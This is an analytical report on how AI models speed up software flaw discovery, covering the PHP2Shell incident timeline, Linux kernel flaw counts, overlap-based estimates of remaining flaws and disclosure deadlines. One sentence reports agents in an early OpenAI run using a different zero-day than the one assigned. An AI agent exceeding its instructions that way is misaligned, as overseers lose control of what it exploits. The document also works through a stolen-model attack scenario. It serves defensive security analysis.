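Models can draft fixes and write tests for them, which would raise repair capacity. The pessimistic case assumes instead that AI speeds up only the search and that people keep repairing flaws at their old pace. The best evidence for faster repair is in Anthropic's May update. Companies using Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the known rate for the open-source reports.

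Anthropic sells the product and did not say how serious those flaws were, but its explanation for the difference is convincing. The companies were fixing their own code and could deploy a change as soon as they were satisfied with it, while an open-source fix normally has to wait for a volunteer. If so, writing fixes is no longer what delays repair in many cases. Pesoli and colleagues expect the shortage to shift to the people who review and release changes, and they see no reason why the number of open-source maintainers should grow with the number of reports.

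Checking findings properly before reporting them also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that has reported 120 flaws, each with evidence that maintainers can reproduce, to 15 open-source projects, and says the maintainers have fixed 80%. These figures are self-reported, and most maintainers could handle an average of eight flaws per project. Still, they suggest that maintainers will act on good reports when they get a manageable number.

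Large, well-staffed projects can manage many more, as Firefox did in April. In part of the Linux kernel, fixes have overtaken reports. Most of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list have far fewer resources. A thief with a copy of the model could search for flaws in the software whose maintainers are furthest behind.

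## The PHP flaws of October 2026: one head start from discovery to attack

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to put pages together. About 69.7% of the sites whose server-side language is known use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The PHP Foundation's team, which maintains the language, is mostly part-time. It has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* (2026).

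On 21 October 2026 the PHP project published fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. Researchers had reported the first flaw privately in August. The people involved have since published most of the dates, so we can follow one head start from discovery to attack.

### Known for two years, fixed in ten weeks

Both flaws arise when a request goes wrong partway through. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while preparing a request's data and may later use the half-prepared data as if it were complete. In the second, a later request uses remnants of an earlier one. The problem goes back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. The project's advisory, in PHP's *News Archive* (2026), lists settings that reduce the risk but says that only an update solves the problem completely.

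PHP's developers had known about the memory problem since 2024, when one of them noticed the first signs around the time of an outside audit. Nobody had yet found a way to attack it, and the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). The security team couldn't agree on one. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation now calls a "structural failure".

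In July 2026 Calif, a Californian security firm, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models. The audit was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, in which security engineers check findings before passing them to maintainers. The dates below come from the foundation's account and the finders' timelines, which OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) summarises.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the fix |
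|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit | 83 |
| 1 August | A Calif researcher finds several possible ways to attack | 81 |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause | 71 |
| 14 August | Calif sends a working demonstration, which PHP confirms the next day | 68 |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports what it began finding on 19 August | 58 |
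| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack | 33 |
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server | 4 |
| 20 October | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online | 1 |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fixes | 0 |

The people involved disagree about how much of this the AI did. Wiz says that with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Ryan Austin, who found the flaws at Calif, makes more modest claims for AI. He says he used no models or tools that others couldn't get, and that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

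The 2024 discovery suggests that both are partly right. Human developers had already noticed the weakness, but researchers using AI turned it into an attack in about two weeks. This fits Fort's view that the strongest models stand out more for building exploits than for spotting errors.

The fix took much longer, 71 days from Calif's report to publication. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed this to the major changes needed in PHP's engine. The same small team had other work, publishing 15 flaws from July and dealing with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI tools, including Claude Mythos, helped check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person made every decision.

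### The attempt on 17 October

Amazon runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot, which look like ordinary machines and record what attackers do to them. On the day of the fix, its analysts searched their old records and found that someone had tried to exploit the PHP flaws four days earlier, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, which Amazon took as a sign of a hostile actor. But TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying "it remains unclear how the actor acquired exploit information".

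The attacker may have used leaked information. Linux distributors and other suppliers had received the patches in advance so that their customers could update quickly, and OpenAI and its partners had been briefing government agencies. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that the known leaks came too late to explain the attempt, since the first was on 20 October. But they show how easily the information could get out. The consultant who posted the catalogue numbers on a forum said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

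Or the attacker may have found the flaws independently. Three groups reported the same underlying problem within two weeks in August, so it would not be surprising if a fourth had found it by October. But the August reports were not entirely independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Google's model. They are better evidence that people with the same model tend to find the same flaws.

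A third possibility, with little evidence to support it, is that someone worked out the flaws from early changes to PHP's code. According to the foundation's timeline, the first public copy of the fix appeared on the morning of 21 October, when the security firm Chainguard released software containing it more than six hours early. Anyone studying the fix on 17 October would have needed a private copy, which would mean the fix had leaked. Public traces of the earlier, stalled work might have given a hint, but nothing reported so far points to any.

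Amazon could also have misread its records. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by Fastly, which carries and filters web traffic, warns that no fixed piece of text identifies these attacks and that two unrelated campaigns looked similar. An anonymous address doesn't prove hostile intent either, because someone who knew about the flaws might have been testing an exploit without permission.

The timing slightly favours a leak over rediscovery. A leak is most likely near the end of the 71 days, when the most people know about the flaws. If someone who had rediscovered them was equally likely to make a first attempt on any of those days, the chance of it falling in the last four would be about 6%. This evidence is weak because rediscovery may have become more likely as more people searched PHP with AI, and because decoys record only a small part of what attackers do. Nobody can yet say which explanation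 is right, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

### The last day of the embargo

PHP had planned its release for 22 October. After the catalogue numbers leaked, PHP moved it forward to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. About half an hour after the new time was announced, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The video was deleted, but copies spread.

Amazon's decoys recorded new attempts from about 02:00, six hours after the video, and Fastly saw the first tool named after the flaws at 03:59. The foundation blamed Chainguard for letting attackers study the fix before other users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive defended the release, saying he had consulted other researchers and had made the fix available to everyone, not only to customers. Chainguard published the fix at 07:41, after the attacks had begun, so its release didn't start them.

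Cloudflare, which protects a large number of websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The number reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. These figures exaggerate the number of attackers. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third were self-labeled as defensive checks.

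### Patching and pulling the plug

The US National Security Agency told organisations on 21 October to take systems offline if they could not patch them immediately. At that point CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had seen no exploitation of the flaws, but the NSA thought attackers were likely to use them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*.

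Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic also temporarily took down some of their sites, according to Goldstein, a security researcher at Vanderbilt University, in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice about the flaws, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

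Taking a site offline closes the flaw at once but makes the service unavailable. Patching was slower. The scanning company Censys still counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable PHP installations on 23 October, two days after the fix, as Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports. Scanners often rely on version numbers, which "proved unreliable", as a Rapid7 researcher told ITPro. The count could be too high, because a supplier may have added the fix to an older version, or too low, because many servers hide their version.

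The new releases covered only PHP 8.2 and later, so owners running older versions had no official release to install. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, 27% of PHP sites ran PHP 7 and 7.7% ran PHP 5. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of installations ran unsupported versions. Part of the difference may be that PHP 8.0 and 8.1 are also unsupported, and that Protos counts sites while Tom's Hardware counts installations. The PHP team did publish minimal source code patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which people could use if they were able to build PHP themselves.

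Some partial measures were quicker. Cloudflare switched on filters for all its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the fix came out. On 26 October, CISA added the flaws to its list of those known to be exploited and gave federal agencies until the 29th to patch, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. That deadline was eight days after publication, whereas the median organisation takes 43 days to finish installing a fix.

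### The confirmed break-ins

Despite all the attempts, few attackers are known to have broken in. In the clearest case, attackers combined a PHP flaw with one in Linux to take full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes the campaign, which Dream Research reported on 26 October. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, which many of their owners may not have known. Palo Alto's research team, Unit 42, checked the attackers' tools and the reported results and confirmed both.

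SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Unit 42 withdrew an early statement linking the PHP flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Sophos, another security firm, also withdrew an early report of a successful break-in at a customer. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, but he had set them up to be easy to exploit.

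The main obstacle seems to have been technical. Modern systems load programs at random places in memory, which makes it hard for an attacker to know where anything is. The layout also varies with the version of PHP and the software around it, so an exploit that works on one server usually fails on the next. A researcher at Pluto Security said that most of the public exploits were unreliable and that people had used AI to write many of them without much care.

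VulnCheck built a better exploit that gets past the memory protection on several versions. The security firm Trail of Bits also has a better one, which it has not released. Its chief executive calls the exploit "production-grade" and says it works on standard configurations. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro still found only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation.

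### What a second holder would have had

Nobody has reported that a thief had a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol during those months, so this scenario is an inference from the timeline. If someone had stolen the model, started searching PHP on the same day as Calif and worked at the same speed, they would have had a working exploit by 14 August, 68 days before any website owner could have installed a fix.

In its tests, Calif took control of current versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three of the most common programs for running websites. A thief could have chosen from a very large number of sites. Few of their operators would have been watching for the attack, since even Cloudflare added its filters only in the last hours.

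Adapting the exploit to each target, which held back the attackers in October, would have been a smaller obstacle. Hacktron found in tests that the leading models could adapt the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open-weight models it tried could not do it at all. If each target took eight hours, one copy of the model running nonstop could have adapted the exploit to about 200 targets in 68 days, and a thief with enough hardware could run many copies. Some of those exploits would no doubt have failed. Hacktron sells security services and chose its own tests, but its result helps explain why there were so many attempts and so few break-ins.

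A careful thief would probably have used the exploit much less than that, to avoid revealing it to decoy servers. A state could have attacked only a few valuable servers, as Buckeye did with the NSA's tools, and might still be inside them after the owners had patched, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already in.

The estimate may be too large for several reasons. The thief would have had to choose PHP, though a language used by most websites is an obvious place to look. Calif's researchers were experts, and someone less skilled would have taken longer. Austin's remark about ordinary tools implies that a paying customer might have found the flaws without stealing anything, but a customer, unlike a thief, has to get past the developer's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, approved defenders can use GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards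 adapted to security work.

A thief who started later would have had less time to use an exploit before the fix. At Calif's pace, a search that began on 1 September would have produced an exploit about five weeks before the fix, and one that began after 6 October would have produced nothing in time. The fix let careful owners protect themselves for the first time. From 21 October the flaws were public, and the thief would have been competing with other attackers for the machines whose owners hadn't patched. There were still tens of millions of those, and the stolen model would have been a better tool for attacking them than most rivals had.

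The new versions also did not fix every flaw in that part of the program. On 23 October PHP announced a related one that remained. It affects only an unusual combination of settings, and PHP left the fix for its next regular release.

Goldstein calls the episode "luck, not a system", because the people who found the flaws first chose to report them. He expects no such head start once an open-weight model can do the same work. Hacktron's tests suggest that the open models it tried could not yet do that work in October, at least when it came to adapting the exploit, though it expects the gap to narrow.

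### Why attackers use so few flaws

The PHP flaws are far from typical because attackers exploited them. By Google's count, attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. The security research group Cisco Talos titled its third-quarter review *Discovery ≠ Exploitation*, and the PHP attacks it saw fit that title. According to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, they were mostly scanning and scattered attempts to install malicious programs.

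The percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit falls when researchers publish more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many as before. If 100,000 flaws become public in a year and attackers exploit 200, the share is 0.2%. If AI had not increased the total and only 50,000 had become public, the same 200 would be 0.4%. The percentage also gives every exploited flaw equal weight, so a flaw used against one firewall counts as much as EternalBlue.

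Flaws that attract attention are much more likely to be attacked than average. Hacktron followed four other sets of serious flaws in the news the same week as PHP's. Vendors or CISA reported attacks on three of them, in a file-compression library, the Plex media server and an older version of the GitLab development platform. They reported none on the fourth, a newer GitLab flaw with the maximum severity score. Plex had published its fixes in early August, but CISA did not list the flaws as exploited until 20 October, so attackers were evidently still finding unpatched machines.

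The overall share of flaws exploited may be low because attackers lack the capacity to exploit more. The PHP case supports this explanation. The flaws were clearly valuable and widely known, but most attackers couldn't make an exploit work reliably. If capacity is the limit, the share is a poor guide to what a thief could do, because a stolen model would supply the missing skill. In that case, the number of exploited flaws should also rise as open-weight models improve.

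Most flaws may instead be of little use to attackers. Many are in programs that an attacker cannot reach, or do too little damage to be worth the trouble, and using a stolen password is often easier. Of the 442 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck credited to Anthropic, two (0.5%) had been exploited. That is close to Google's figure, although some of the 442 were so recent that attackers had had little time to use them. This is probably the best explanation of why ordinary flaws go unexploited, but it is less reassuring about someone who steals a model, because the thief can ignore the useless flaws.

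Exploitation may also go unnoticed. Amazon found the attempt of 17 October only by going back through its records once it knew what to look for, and the foundation's director was still saying afterwards that there had been no reported exploitation before the fix. Japan's computer emergency centre warns that a server without the known traces of an attack may still have been broken into. Hidden attacks can hardly account for most of the other 99.8%, since attackers would have to have used tens of thousands of flaws in secret. But a state using a stolen model against a few chosen targets would need only a handful of flaws, and missing all of them would barely change Google's percentage.

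## The Linux kernel: is the stock of flaws shrinking?

The PHP team fixed two flaws in October and announced a related one two days later. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is suited to testing whether repairs like these eventually leave fewer flaws to find, because several AI models have searched it and its developers work in public. It runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers, and has more than 40 million lines of code.

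Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, still manages its releases. He accepts new features for about two weeks, called the merge window, and then publishes a release candidate, or test version, every week until the software is stable. After the first candidate, developers are supposed to send only fixes, and the number of fixes should fall each week. Torvalds writes a short note with each candidate, and his notes from 2026 roughly record how AI searches affected the kernel's maintainers.

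### Duplicates and oversized releases

In mid-May, Torvalds wrote that AI reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (GamingOnLinux, 2026). He attributed this to "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in LinuxBot's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. Maintainers were spending their time pointing people to fixes made a week or a month earlier. Torvalds concluded that flaws found by AI are hardly secret, so handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time.

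The next release candidate was much larger than usual for that stage. According to Kundu's *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*, Torvalds complained about irrelevant changes, many of them prompted by AI, and warned that even a trivial fix can cause a new problem.

By August Torvalds had stopped expecting the numbers to fall. He thought the sixth release candidate for Linux 7.2 was the biggest sixth candidate in years, and he described the size of the seventh as the new normal, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). By one count the seventh contained more than 400 fixes. One of them, mentioned in Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates*, corrected an eight-year-old error in the kernel's memory management.

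The number of kernel flaws in the CVE catalogue rose too. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* gives about 500 per release for much of the Linux 6 series, over 1,000 for Linux 7.0 and over 1,500 for Linux 7.2. The number rose because people were searching the code harder, not because the code had suddenly become worse. Many of the flaws they found were minor and in drivers for obscure hardware. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains networking code, wrote "We are completely overwhelmed" and estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 changes his team handled for Linux 7.3 were low-priority work prompted by AI.

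Some maintainers responded by deleting old code. In April a developer proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of network drivers for decades-old hardware, and later releases dropped other old drivers. Like Mozilla's redesign of the Firefox sandbox, this removes flaws that nobody has found. But the kernel keeps growing and has reached nearly 42 million lines, according to Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, so 28,000 lines is less than 0.1% of it.

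### The claim about BPF

The first good news came on 8 November, with the second release candidate for Linux 7.4. Alexei Starovoitov maintains BPF, a part of the kernel that lets people run small programs safely inside it, for example to monitor network traffic. He had told Torvalds that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds passed this on but added, according to Linuxiac, "I think most other areas haven't reached that point yet".

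Some coverage went further than Torvalds did. The title of the Russian news article *В Linux 7.4 исправления ошибок впервые обогнали поток отчётов от ИИ* (2026) translates as "In Linux 7.4, bug fixes overtake the stream of AI reports for the first time", but the article itself limits the claim to BPF. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Torvalds's comment "sounds lovely if true" without mentioning that it concerned one subsystem. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* refers to "AI-written fixes". Torvalds wrote only of "various AI fixes", which may just mean fixes for flaws that AI had found, and he did not identify any patch as written by a model.

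The claim is also hard to check. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out that it is one maintainer's impression, relayed second-hand and without counts. Kernel developers had dropped the label for AI-assisted changes in October, and only about a tenth of changes carried it before then.

Still, there are reasons why BPF might be ahead. Starovoitov contributed 40 changes to that release candidate, more than anyone else, and many came with a test that will catch the error if it returns. A developer at Meta had been using AI to review BPF and networking patches before they entered the kernel. Linux Stans suggests this early review is why BPF improved first, since a flaw caught in review never becomes a bug report.

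### A smaller backlog or a smaller stock

The backlog shrinks when fixes outnumber new reports. The stock also includes flaws that nobody has noticed, and it shrinks when programmers fix more flaws than they add, however many reports arrive. Two invented subsystems show how the two can move in opposite directions.

| Per week | Busy code, many maintainers | Stable code, few maintainers |
|---|---|---|
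| New reports | 30 | 100 |
| Fixes | 40 | 40 |
| New flaws that programmers add | 45 | 10 |
| Change in the backlog | Down 10 | Up 60 |
| Change in the stock | Up 5 | Down 30 |

BPF could resemble the first column, with a growing stock of flaws despite its good news, while an overwhelmed part of the kernel could resemble the second and be getting safer. Nobody has measured how many flaws programmers add to either part. A backlog can also shrink because people stop sending reports or because maintainers get faster at rejecting bad ones, as readers quoted by Linux Stans suggested.

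The CVE figures give some reason to think that the kernel's stock of flaws is falling. Maintainers now fix about three times as many catalogued flaws per release as they did in the Linux 6 series. If the old rate of 500 per release roughly matched the number of flaws that programmers were adding, and programmers add no more today, the stock is falling by about 1,000 per release. Both assumptions are doubtful. Programmers may be adding more flaws now, since the merge window for Linux 7.4 brought in a record 19,671 changes, 21% more than the one before. And maintainers may for years have fixed fewer flaws than programmers added, which would explain why AI models found so many.

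Three kinds of evidence would show depletion more directly:

- Searches of equal effort find fewer flaws each time.
- Searchers increasingly find flaws that somebody else has already reported.
- Each new model finds fewer flaws than the last in code that earlier models have searched.

An equal-effort test would need a baseline, because a model does not find the same flaws every time. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran each of 24 combinations of model and set-up twice on the same program. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of all the flaws found across the two runs turned up in both. A second search of unrepaired code would therefore find many flaws that the first missed, and a search after repairs would have to find far fewer to count as evidence that the stock is shrinking.

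Models find well-known kinds of flaw more consistently than other kinds. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times. When a model found a flaw that the security company Snyk's scanner also reports, it did so in all five scans 85% of the time. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared in every scan, and about half appeared once. Some of those were probably false alarms, but a real flaw that a model notices in one scan out of five would survive several rounds of searching.

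### Successive searches of the same code

OpenAI ran the largest known search of the kernel in mid-October, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the process. One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user of the machine can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them on test machines, and a further group wrote exploits for the most promising.

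OpenAI grouped exploits that relied on the same error and counted 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. An attacker would first need access to the machine. The whole run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit. These figures are OpenAI's own. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits used a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use, so OpenAI added an independent check.

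Seven per cent of the kernel's 40 million lines is 2.8 million, which gives one such flaw for every 3,000 lines. That happens to match the rule of thumb for serious flaws in commercial code that Freedom to Tinker gave in 2004. Many other people had searched the kernel with AI in the six months before OpenAI's search. The agents chose the most exposed code, so this density can't be extended to the other 93% of the kernel.

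Yan Shoshitaishvili and a group of undergraduates at Arizona State University searched the kernel earlier in the year, according to an account of his talk on WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security firm ESET. Their benchmark was the 479 kernel flaws that the Washington Post had credited to Mythos in June. With older GPT models, they found about 300 flaws. The total rose to about 600 when they organised the search better, and to about 1,000 when they also gave the models the properties of known flaws.

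AI models have also searched the Firefox browser repeatedly. Anthropic's models searched it twice. ITPro reports that GPT-6 Cyber, the OpenAI model used for the October kernel scan, then found 81 high-severity flaws, which Mozilla has fixed.

| Code | Search | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 14 of high severity |
| Firefox | Claude Mythos Preview, spring | 180 of high severity |
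| Firefox | GPT-6 Cyber, by November | 81 of high severity |
| Linux kernel | Claude Mythos, by June | 479 |
| Linux kernel | Arizona State with older GPT models, by August | About 300, then 600, then 1,000 |
| Linux kernel | GPT-6 Cyber, October | 1,724 reproduced, in 7% of the code |

The kernel totals keep rising, which suggests that the stock of flaws isn't shrinking, but the searchers also kept trying harder. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* notes that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI model, had produced only 24 exploits of the kind that the October scan produced in the hundreds. Arizona State's results are the most revealing, because the group more than tripled its total without a newer generation of models. Existing models could already have found most of those flaws, but nobody had searched well enough. This supports Fort's argument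 about the system around a model.

The evidence from Firefox is more encouraging. After Mozilla had spent months repairing the browser, a newer model found 81 high-severity flaws, fewer than half as many as Mythos Preview had found. OpenAI may have searched less thoroughly than Mozilla, which would also lower the count, and Firefox had gained new code since the spring. Still, 81 is about as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

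### Estimating the total from the overlap

Rediscovery in the kernel is now very common. OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days. By then, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43, and people were reporting or discussing 299 in public. If no flaw belongs to more than one of these groups, 403 flaws, or 43%, were already known outside the company. Some may have become known through OpenAI's own early reports, which would not be rediscovery. But even half that share would be far above the 5.76% a year rediscovery rate that RAND found in its private collection of zero-days.

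The method that Geer borrowed from biologists turns an overlap like this into an estimate of the total, *N*. Suppose two independent searches of the same program find *n*₁ = 200 and *n*₂ = 150 flaws, with *m* = 60 in common. The first search found 40% of the second's flaws, and so probably about 40% of all the flaws there are:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 500

The two searches found 290 different flaws between them, so about 210 remain.

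The estimate is too low if the searches have the same blind spots. Suppose a flaw that the first search found is *c* times as likely to turn up in the second as an average flaw is. The overlap is then *c* times as large as it would be for independent searches, and the true total is

*N* = *c* × *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With *c* = 2, the program contains 1,000 flaws, and 710 of them remain. In practice *c* is unknown, because calculating it requires knowing about the flaws that both searches missed. It can also be below 1, for instance when a thief deliberately searches code that defenders have neglected, in which case the estimate is too high.

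Experiments with known flaws suggest that *c* is well above 1 for AI models. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find flaws that AI systems had already discovered in real software. There were 21 flaws that all ten models found and 11 that none did. If each model had an independent 60% chance of finding each flaw, all ten would find about 0.6% of the flaws and all ten would miss about 0.01%, so in a set of a hundred flaws both groups would probably be empty. An estimate based on the overlap between these ten models would leave out the 11 real flaws that they all missed.

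Different models do find different flaws, though. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24 combinations found 265 flaws. The most productive combination found only 60.4% of them over two runs, and 14.3% came from a single model. Defenders who use several models will therefore find more flaws than those who run one model repeatedly. The overlap between different companies' models is also better evidence about the total number of flaws than the duplicates Torvalds complained about in May, which came from people using the same tools.

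The same reasoning, applied to the October scan, suggests that everyone else had found about 43% of the unfixed flaws of this kind in the code that OpenAI searched. That would leave more than half still unknown to the public six months after Mythos Preview appeared. The true share found would be lower if OpenAI and the others tended to miss the same flaws.

### Anthropic shortens its deadlines

Rediscovery is changing how long finders keep flaws private. In a mailing-list message of 22 May (Openwall, 2026), someone who handles flaw reports asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk. The writer particularly worried that AI services might train on users' input, so that a confidential report pasted into a model could help other users find the same flaw.

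In November, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws it reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* lists them alongside the old ones.

| Period | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| From report to publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Without a reply, before Anthropic asks an outside coordinator to step in | 30 days | 15 days |
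| From a patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic says the old rules assumed that people fixed flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same ones. It says "Neither assumption holds today" and reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Better models would increase rediscovery even if the stock of flaws had not changed, because each searcher would find a larger share of it. The trend is therefore better evidence that others will find a secret flaw than that flaws are running out.

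The benefit of a shorter deadline is easy to calculate if the rate of rediscovery is known. If somebody else has a 10% chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance is 27% over 90 days and 10% over 30. But a shorter deadline helps only if the maintainers fix the flaw in time. Otherwise Anthropic publishes an unfixed flaw. The PHP team needed 71 days. Under the new rules, Anthropic would have published almost four weeks before the fix, even with the 14-day extension it may grant to maintainers who are making progress.

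Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows more time for exceptionally complex repairs, and its new limits apply only to reports sent from 1 January 2027. The company is already holding serious reports that have passed the old 90-day limit and has given their maintainers another 30 days.

### Have the models found most of what is there?

Timothée Chauvin, who co-wrote an analysis of Mythos with the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks the worst may be over for code that defenders have searched. He guesses that Mythos Preview, earlier models and methods such as fuzzing have together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code Mythos reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos did.

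Chauvin argues that there were always too few human experts to read most code. Attackers and defenders each covered a small part of it and rarely found the same flaws, which favoured attackers. Models can read nearly all code, and he thinks severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone looks for them in the right place. On this view, Mythos found thousands mainly because nobody had looked before, which can happen only once. He presents the figure as his best guess and accepts that the opposite view is reasonable.

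The Firefox results are roughly consistent with his view. The two Claude searches found 194 high-severity flaws, 71% of the 275 found by all three searches. GPT-6 Cyber must have missed some flaws, which would lower the share, but flaws found by other methods would raise it.

The kernel shows no sign of a shrinking stock of flaws. OpenAI's October scan found 545 flaws that let an ordinary user take control of the machine, not counting the 403 already known to others. That is more than the 479 flaws of all kinds credited to Mythos by June. Anthropic may have searched only part of the kernel, or spent much less on it, in which case the kernel was never "reviewed" in the sense that Chauvin's estimate requires. But the kernel is among the most important open-source software, so if the estimate doesn't cover it, it's hard to know which programs it does cover.

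Chauvin also lists kinds of flaw that are harder to spot by reading code, including errors in which a program keeps using memory it has already released and errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The eight-year-old flaw that developers fixed in August combined the two. Models can find some of these kinds of flaw, since both of the Linux flaws that Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists with CVE numbers involve memory used after its release. The kernel probably has more of them than most software because it manages memory directly and does many things at once.

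Stronger models may find flaws that weaker ones missed in code they had already read. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models. The best found 116 flaws, the next best 56, and three open-weight models between 13 and 19 each. The number of functions a model inspected in a search was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with the number of flaws it found, so success seems to depend on whether the model recognises a flaw when it sees one.

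In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested this on six flaws or groups of flaws linked to Mythos. They gave three public models the exact files to examine. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. The models usually settled quickly on a different plausible error in the same file. Anthropic had publicised several of these flaws because they were impressive, so they are harder to find than average. A future model could still find flaws that Mythos missed, just as Mythos found flaws that these three models mostly missed.

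New code adds flaws even after people have searched the old code thoroughly. As in the model of a pool that refills, the rate of discovery should eventually fall to the rate at which programmers introduce errors, so catching errors before release helps most. Sashiko, an AI review system that a Google engineer announced in March, has completed about 191,000 reviews of kernel patches, according to Linux Stans. WeLiveSecurity's columnist hopes that with such checks, discoveries will peak and very few new flaws will appear for a period afterward, but admits that this may be a dream. Reviewers would have to keep up with programmers who also use AI and produce more code than before.

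Finally, Chauvin's estimate applies only to code that somebody has reviewed. Anthropic's open-source scans covered more than 1,000 projects, and its partners searched their own products, but much commercial and abandoned software has never been searched this way.

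## A stolen model, worked through by date of theft

Nobody has reported the theft of a model that finds flaws in bulk, so this case is hypothetical. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in large numbers, and that maintainers can't fix them as fast as Anthropic reports them. Ozment and Schechter found that years of repair left fewer flaws in OpenBSD's original code. Chauvin thinks AI has already found most of the severe flaws in the code that Mythos reviewed, although the Linux kernel shows little sign of this. Together, these claims suggest that an early theft would be worse than a late one, but none of these sources draws that conclusion.

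### Three dates

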